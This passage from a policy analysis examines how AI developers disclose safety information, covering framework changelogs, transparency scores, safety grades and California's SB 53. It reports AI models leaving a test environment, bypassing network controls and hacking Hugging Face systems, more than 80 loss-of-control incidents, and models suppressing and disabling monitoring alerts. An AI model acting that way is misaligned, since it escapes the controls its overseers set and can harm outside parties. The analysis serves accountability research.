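Developers were also less open about the weakenings. On the strict reading, they did not mention 70% of them, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. OpenAI's second version, for instance, has a footnote saying that models derived from one below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the footnote. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version refers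 only to acceleration from "historical rates", although DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

This pattern resembles the charity returns, where nearly all the known errors made overhead look lower. If the people who write changelogs were only overlooking changes, they should miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal the weakenings, and suggests that the writers may simply be promoting new measures they helped introduce. A developer can produce this pattern without intending to, much as a charity can when it corrects only the mistakes that hurt it.

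Long explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments in version 3.0, but did not announce, or only partly announced, 58 of the 86 material changes. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, works better. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

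SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material modification, which is different from listing what changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. There are too few revisions to show that the law made things worse, but these figures give no sign that it helped.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and other Claude runs and models did the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. Two other Claude models classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, and their agreement with Zhu fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements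 were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. An earlier round of checking had moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced, which affects only the lenient rate.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated documents, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes. But there are many unannounced changes however one counts them, and readers can check each one against the published texts.

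### Statements about training data

Outsiders have no such text to consult when a developer describes its training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Shen and colleagues use this law and the EU's rules to illustrate their three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book learns little from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. She would need to submit the text and be told whether it was in the training data, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. No current policy requires developers to provide this. An auditor checking whether the data represent the public would need a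 large random sample or the whole dataset.

The enforcement gap is the lack of a way to make sure that developers meet their disclosure duty truthfully. Questioning the model does not settle what was in its training data. A model can have memorised a passage without reproducing it, and it can reproduce a passage that was not in its data by combining fragments from elsewhere. Even if a developer hands over samples, an investigator has to check whether it really used them and whether it left anything out. The second check is much harder because the investigator has to know what to look for. Questioning the model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned.

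AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would most likely come through California's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A candid developer may face much larger copyright or privacy claims, so saying too little can be less risky.

The impact gap is the gap between accurate disclosure and better conduct. A developer could comply by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by describing them all as publicly available online content. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the material, rather than consumers, who would be overwhelmed by it.

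Training data also directly affect the accuracy of safety reports. If a model saw a test's questions during training, its score may reflect memorised answers. This could make the model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, or safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. Statistical methods can detect some of the overlap between training data and test questions, but a reader of a system card usually has to trust the developer's statement that it removed the test questions.

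### What the reports leave out

Most research on omissions covers ordinary model cards rather than the long system cards of frontier developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 75% had any safety-specific fields, and 21% mentioned an acceptable-use policy. Many cards warned that the model might produce harmful content but did not explain how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

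Part of that study counts safety-related keywords, which is a crude method because a card can mention security without giving useful information about it. Most of these models fall outside the frontier laws, so the study is better evidence of what developers do when nobody requires more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that major developers' transparency declined after an early improvement.

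An outsider can find what a frontier developer has left out of a report only by comparing it with a second record, as researchers did with charity returns. METR has come closest to having such a record, because Anthropic has let it read unpublished material. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly (METR 2026). In May, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). This was partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its size and wording. METR also noted that the February report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

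The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

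The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so the figure was not false, but the sentence left out a doubt that mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. A charity would mislead donors in much the same way if it reported 24.9% overhead under a 25% limit while privately thinking the true figure might be 26%.

Some omissions have good reasons. Anthropic explained in an earlier risk report that it had removed text that might help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. But readers cannot judge whether a particular deletion meets that test. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.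 METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication would not have settled the question.

The lack of proven false figures is therefore only mildly reassuring. Reporters exposed false zeros in charity returns by checking them against other records, but few people outside an AI company have seen the equivalent records. Anthropic could review and edit even METR's summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card before METR (2026) approved it. The criticisms above are mainly of Anthropic partly because it let METR see its private reports, and a developer that showed such reports to nobody would have given reviewers much less to criticise.

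## Do AI transparency scores and safety grades change what developers do?

Transparency scores have led some AI developers to publish more. In 2024, the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index released new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 topics. There is much less evidence that a score or grade has changed how a developer tests, secures or releases its models. Since 2024, developers have also become less willing to cooperate.

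### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about itself and its main AI model. Of these, 34 cover what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power, and 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover how people use the model and how the company deals with misuse. A company that publishes the results of a risk test earns the point whether the results are good or bad.

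1. The company writes a report that answers all 100 indicators. If an important company refuses, the researchers search its public documents instead.
2. Two researchers score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
3. The company sees its scores and the reasons for them, and can contest them or clarify what it disclosed. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average at this stage, and one company, AI21 Labs, gained 19.

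Letting companies contest their scores corrects real mistakes. For the six companies that sent no report in 2025, the researchers also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. But a company that argues its case at length will usually score higher than an equally open one that ignores the researchers' email, so the score partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

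### Did developers really become more secretive?

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish information they had kept private. Three smaller developers got about half their points from this new information. Some of it was valuable, such as the computing power used in training, while some was easy to give, such as statements that a company had not used human workers to create training data.

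The lower 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the four companies new to the Index scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

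Some companies' scores still fell sharply. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered its score. Meta wrote its own in both years, so a refusal to take part cannot explain its fall, although the stricter indicators might explain some of it. Growing secrecy is clearest when a company withholds information it used to publish. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

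Companies have also become less willing to help. The share of those the researchers contacted that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Charity Navigator did not have this problem with its original ratings, because every charity it wanted to rate had to file a return that it could use. SB 53 gives AI watchdogs similar disclosures on catastrophic risks, but it covers little of the information on data, energy and cost that the Index looks for. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before the law took effect, so their results cannot show whether it made developers more open.

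The largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46 on the Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. The Index has no equivalent of a fourth star that would give a company just short of it a strong reason to improve.

Scoring has probably had some effect on what developers say about security. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the Index. But the two groups of companies differ, and a company can describe its security without having improved it.

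### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades AI developers on what they do as well as what they disclose. Its stated aim is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies graded answered.

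Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling future AI systems. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave Bs and others Ds.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A+ is 4.3) |
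|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade rose. OpenAI's score was 0.02 short of a C+, so a very small change may have lowered its grade. The institute also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which could have lowered some grades even if the developers' conduct did not change.

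The panel's views affect the results too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. Six of the nine companies received a failing grade for their plans to control future systems, and none scored above a D+. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. More seriously, the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". An inaccurate safety report could therefore raise a developer's grade, just as misallocating a salary could add a star to a charity's rating.

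Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, citing the number of companies that now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, despite getting bad grades from the institute over the same years.

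### The whistleblowing policies

The Safety Index most plausibly influenced the publication of whistleblowing policies, which set out how a company's staff can report dangers and how the company will protect them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised OpenAI as the only company to have published its policy. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* then cited the Index in criticizing Anthropic and others. By November, Anthropic had said in its survey response that it planned to share more of its policy publicly, according to the Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It had published a policy by the summer of 2026.

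The Index may have helped, but Anthropic had other reasons to act. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the nonprofit AIWI had been lobbying AI companies publicly and privately to publish their policies. AIWI also supported the institute's research on the subject, so the two groups' influence is hard to separate. California had also just passed SB 53, which has its own rules on whistleblowing.

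The link between criticism and change is more direct at OpenAI. AIWI and a group of experts evaluated the company's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy and sent their findings to its leaders. OpenAI then expanded the policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. SB 53 took effect the same month, so the law may also have contributed to the change. Still, a detailed critique of one document gives a company more guidance than a letter grade.

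Publishing a policy is also one of the easier changes a watchdog can ask a company to make. The Safety Index asks for a much harder one when it recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers. A published policy also does not guarantee that a company treats whistleblowers well. AIWI warns that a company can score highly for transparency with a poor policy, and the Safety Index's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

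### Three verdicts on xAI

A customer checking how open xAI is would find conflicting ratings. *AI Transparency Atlas* ranks xAI among the best-documented developers, while the 2025 Transparency Index, published the same month, ranks it joint last.

| Rating | What it measures | xAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Atlas | How complete public documents are, with extra weight on safety | About 80% | About 80% | About 80% |
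| Transparency Index, 2025 | How many of 100 specific facts a company discloses | 14 | 46 | 31 |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | How good experts think its safety practices are | F | C+ | D+ |

Differences in what the two scorecards emphasise explain little of the gap. The Atlas gives nearly half its marks for safety tests and critical risks, while the Transparency Index has many more questions about data and computing. But a developer that disclosed everything except its training data and computing could score 80% on the Atlas and 71 on the Index. xAI also earned none of the Index's ten points for risks and safeguards, the subjects that count heavily in the Atlas.

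The two ratings probably differ mainly because they are based on different documents and standards. The Index scored Grok 3, while the Atlas reviewed the documentation for a later model, Grok 4.1, and that documentation covers harmful requests and attacks on the model at length. The Index also requires particular facts. In the Atlas, three language models read search results and vote on whether a company covers each topic in detail, only mentions it or leaves it out. A developer can therefore write in detail about a risk without giving the facts the Index requires.

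The Safety Index grades the quality of xAI's practices. Its reviewers criticised the company because no procedure connected its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. A company could describe a system with this gap fully and honestly, earn a high transparency score, and still deserve an F for safety.

The Atlas shows that reading AI disclosures has become very cheap. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, while the 2025 Transparency Index took its researchers a year. A watchdog could compare every developer's documents each week. But neither method checks whether the documents are true, and a developer can quote whichever rating makes it look best.

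### Who could play the donor's part?

Charity ratings matter to charities because donors can give elsewhere. Business customers, investors, insurers, staff and government buyers could put similar pressure on an AI developer. The available evidence is mostly about whether these groups have reason to apply that pressure, and it does not show any of them changing a decision because of a system card or a score.

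The indirect evidence is strongest for business customers. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that these buyers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data. But Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling its models mainly to businesses, scored only 39, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency did not suit a business-focused developer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the grades raise questions about how AI suppliers govern themselves, but warns that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs. Business customers also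 have more reason to worry about copyright claims and unreliable answers than about catastrophic risks.

Share prices responded to mine-safety news, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when Wan and colleagues scored them, so a worrying system card could not move their stock in the same way. Investors might even prefer a developer to disclose less, since publishing a risk can make it easier for an injured customer to sue.

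An insurer has a stronger reason to want the truth, because it would have to pay for an accident it covered. It could also ask for the test results behind a safety report before agreeing to a policy. Insurers of nonprofits' bonds got similar access to the nonprofits' books.

Staff have already made a developer change its behavior without needing its public reports. In July 2024, insiders at OpenAI revealed that the company's confidentiality agreements appeared to require them to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied trying to stop staff from raising such concerns, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

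Governments are large customers, but they may want fewer safeguards. According to the Safety Index, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government agency that chose AI suppliers this way would reward the developer that set the fewest limits on use.

Lawmakers seem the most likely to have acted on a score. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 Transparency Index influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own project's influence, but the link to the EU is direct, because Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The Code already seems to have affected what at least one developer publishes. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google included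 that risk in its next safety framework.

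## Has disclosure let anyone hold an AI developer to account so far?

Disclosure has only partly let anyone hold an AI developer to account. In 2026 a watchdog used OpenAI's own published documents to accuse it of breaking SB 53, and California's Attorney General sued the company over its safety practices. But the accusation led to no public ruling, the lawsuit relies on older laws, and there is no sign that any developer has paid a penalty under SB 53. The law's reporting duty also did not cover the year's most prominent AI safety incident, which OpenAI announced even though California did not require it to.

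### GPT-5.3-Codex and a promise with two readings

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The card describes GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution.

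Those safeguards were meant to hinder people trying to use the model for attacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

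OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

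If OpenAI had in fact left the extra safeguards out, whether it broke its framework depends on what the framework required and what the model could do:

| What the framework required | If the model lacked long-range autonomy | If the model had it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |
| Extra safeguards only if such a model also had long-range autonomy | OpenAI followed its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |

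OpenAI therefore had to be right about both the wording and the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, disputed the company's account of the wording, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

Whether the model had long-range autonomy was no easier to settle. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This description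 does not prove that the model had long-range autonomy, because a person can steer a model through a long task.

OpenAI also assumed that the model had reached the hacking threshold when it could not tell, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy when it could not measure autonomy directly. This difference could be reasonable if the autonomy results were much clearer than the hacking results, but it meant that the extra safeguards depended on a judgement by the company that would have had to build them.

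California's Attorney General could have settled the matter, since only that office can sue under SB 53. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There has been no public finding for or against OpenAI since. Outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the complaint and rejected it, are still examining it, or never opened an investigation. Donors to Kids Wish Network had the same difficulty with the IRS's audit.

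Disclosure made this dispute possible. OpenAI's published framework contained the promise that the Midas Project compared with the company's conduct, and the system card gave the rating that triggered the promise. Outsiders also read and used these documents far better than they usually have with charity reports. Within five days of the card's publication, the Midas Project had compared it with the framework and a national magazine had reported both sides of the dispute.

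Disclosure did not lead to action in this case, partly because the requirement was poorly specified. SB 53 lets a developer write the rule by which the state will judge it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to treat safety frameworks that way, so an unclear promise may protect a developer better than a clear one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

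If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, SB 53's good-faith exemption could excuse it for saying that it had complied. It is less clear that an honest misreading would excuse a failure to follow the framework. Only a court could decide that, and none has considered the question.

### The incident that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised some systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face found that the intrusion had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

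SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law generally counts a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

The law's exception for models that deceive their developer might still have applied, if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But bypassing a control is not always deception, and people can reasonably disagree about how much an event raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that the incident doesn't, the state may not hear of it.

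However, a mandatory report would not have informed the public, because the state keeps such reports confidential. OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave the public more information than SB 53 would have, even if the law had covered the incident.

OpenAI had reasons to disclose the incident that had little to do with openness. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret when the victim already knew. No one outside a developer would know about an incident that stayed within its own systems, so the July announcement is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news about such incidents.

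European law came closer than California's to covering the July incident, because the EU's Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

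A similar event could escape the EU rules. They apply to serious incidents, so a model's escape from its test environment might not count if it did little damage, even if it could have done a great deal. The AI Act also deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before that point, so an experimental model that its developer never sells could be hard to bring under the Act. In any case, the European Commission could not have fined OpenAI for silence in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

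### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

A month after its announcement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation.

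This request addressed a gap in SB 53, which requires a public report only once a developer releases a model. Until then, the state relies mainly on the developer's confidential summaries, which normally arrive every three months. The July incident involved experimental models and lasted about two and a half days.

OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also stood to gain from a stricter law. It had already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. A law that required similar measures everywhere would add little to OpenAI's costs but would make its rivals pay for them too.

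Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, instead told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI and Wiener thus agreed that the existing law was too weak, although they had been on opposite sides when California passed it. This supports the argument that disclosure can teach legislators what to regulate next, although in this case they learned from an announcement that SB 53 had not required.

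### The Attorney General investigates

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident, and on 30 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. By then the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to step up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

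The subpoena probably rests on the general power that California's Government Code gives the Attorney General to demand evidence during an investigation. That power is much older than SB 53, and using it does not require first showing that an event met SB 53's definition of an incident. The office could therefore investigate something that OpenAI had no duty to report under that law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company's announcement. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules rather than SB 53. Those laws have different legal tests and remedies from SB 53.

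| Law | What the state has to show | What the state can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer broke one of the law's duties, such as following its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, repayment, and an order to stop |
| Public nuisance | Interference with rights that a community shares | An order to end the nuisance |

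The fine under the Unfair Competition Law depends largely on what the court counts as one violation. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company's for-profit arm. If the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents once each for both defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had received a misleading assurance, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state is also asking for any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could affect the company more than either fine.

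*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) separates the claims under the Unfair Competition Law. One is that OpenAI deceived people with false or misleading statements about the safety of its models. Another is that it acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI disclosed, but the unfairness claim would stand even if the company had never published anything. Bonta's public argument was more about conduct than disclosure. In remarks quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he compared AI models to cars and toys and said that companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

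The deception claim uses OpenAI's published promises as evidence. According to the complaint, the company had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its models had already left the test environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

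### More than 80 incidents

The investigation has revealed one important fact. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If both counts use the same definition, the public knew of about a third of them.

Many of the others may have been minor, and the numbers alone do not show that OpenAI hid anything serious. According to the complaint, the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that had appeared since the incident.

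The gap between 27 and 80 resembles what researchers found when they compared charities' returns with telemarketers' reports. A reader of OpenAI's public statements could not have noticed the missing incidents, just as a reader of a charity's return could not see fees that the charity had left out. But the telemarketers' reports came from a third party, while both of these totals came from OpenAI. Investigators who could compel answers obtained the larger total, but they still have to find out whether it is complete.

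Another OpenAI disclosure comes closer to SB 53's definition of an incident than the July attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that models running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A model that does this to mislead its developer might count as reportable deception if this also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one to the state or whether officials thought it should have.

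### How much credit does SB 53 deserve?

There is a strong case that SB 53 missed the event it was meant for. Legislators wanted to learn about dangers that only developers could see. A loss of control that hurts nobody is the least harmful warning they could hope to get, yet the law mostly requires reports only after someone has been killed or injured. The July incident became public because it had an outside victim, and the total of more than 80 came from an investigation under other powers.

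Other parts of SB 53 may still have been useful here, since a developer's framework must also cover models that only its own staff use. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If the published framework contained the same commitments, the state might also have had a claim under SB 53. Bonta's reasons for choosing older laws are not public, but he may have preferred those laws because they allow a court to order changes in conduct and because the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had shown how easily a developer can argue over the wording of its framework.

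On a more hopeful reading, published commitments gave critics and officials something to enforce. This is true of the Midas Project's complaint, which could not have existed without the framework, and of the state's deception claim. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring and a research report, published a month later, in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In the charity sector, regulators took decades to close Cancer Fund of America.

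Still, SB 53 deserves only a little of the credit. OpenAI published a safety framework and system cards before the law existed, and deceiving the public was already illegal in California. SB 53 added a duty to keep the promises in a framework, but officials have not publicly used it. The law clearly failed as a way of reporting incidents like this one, but whether it helps enforce promises is untested.

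The lawsuits may also make developers less candid. OpenAI's admissions about monitoring now appear in a case against it, while a rival that noticed the same problem and kept quiet would have given the state less to quote. A private suit raises the same concern for the whole industry. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying heavily on the companies' and their leaders' own statements about the dangers of AI.

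One of those statements was not fully voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic amended the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to the complaint, the company warned there that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could underwrite. Anthropic could stop publishing research about its models if lawsuits made that too costly, but it would find it much harder to leave a serious risk out of a share offering, because investors who lost money could sue over the omission.

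## What would let outsiders verify AI safety reports?

To verify a developer's safety reports, someone else would have to compare them with records the public can't see. Auditors, government specialists and employees could do this, and common rules for tests would make their work easier. The hardest problem is independence, because in most current arrangements the developer chooses its examiner, pays for the work and decides what the examiner may see.

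In theory, California's SB 53 already includes such checks. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, says it trusts companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert group. So far, the verification part is much less developed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on accountability, partly because it does not require independent audits, and finds that it creates no dedicated regulator.

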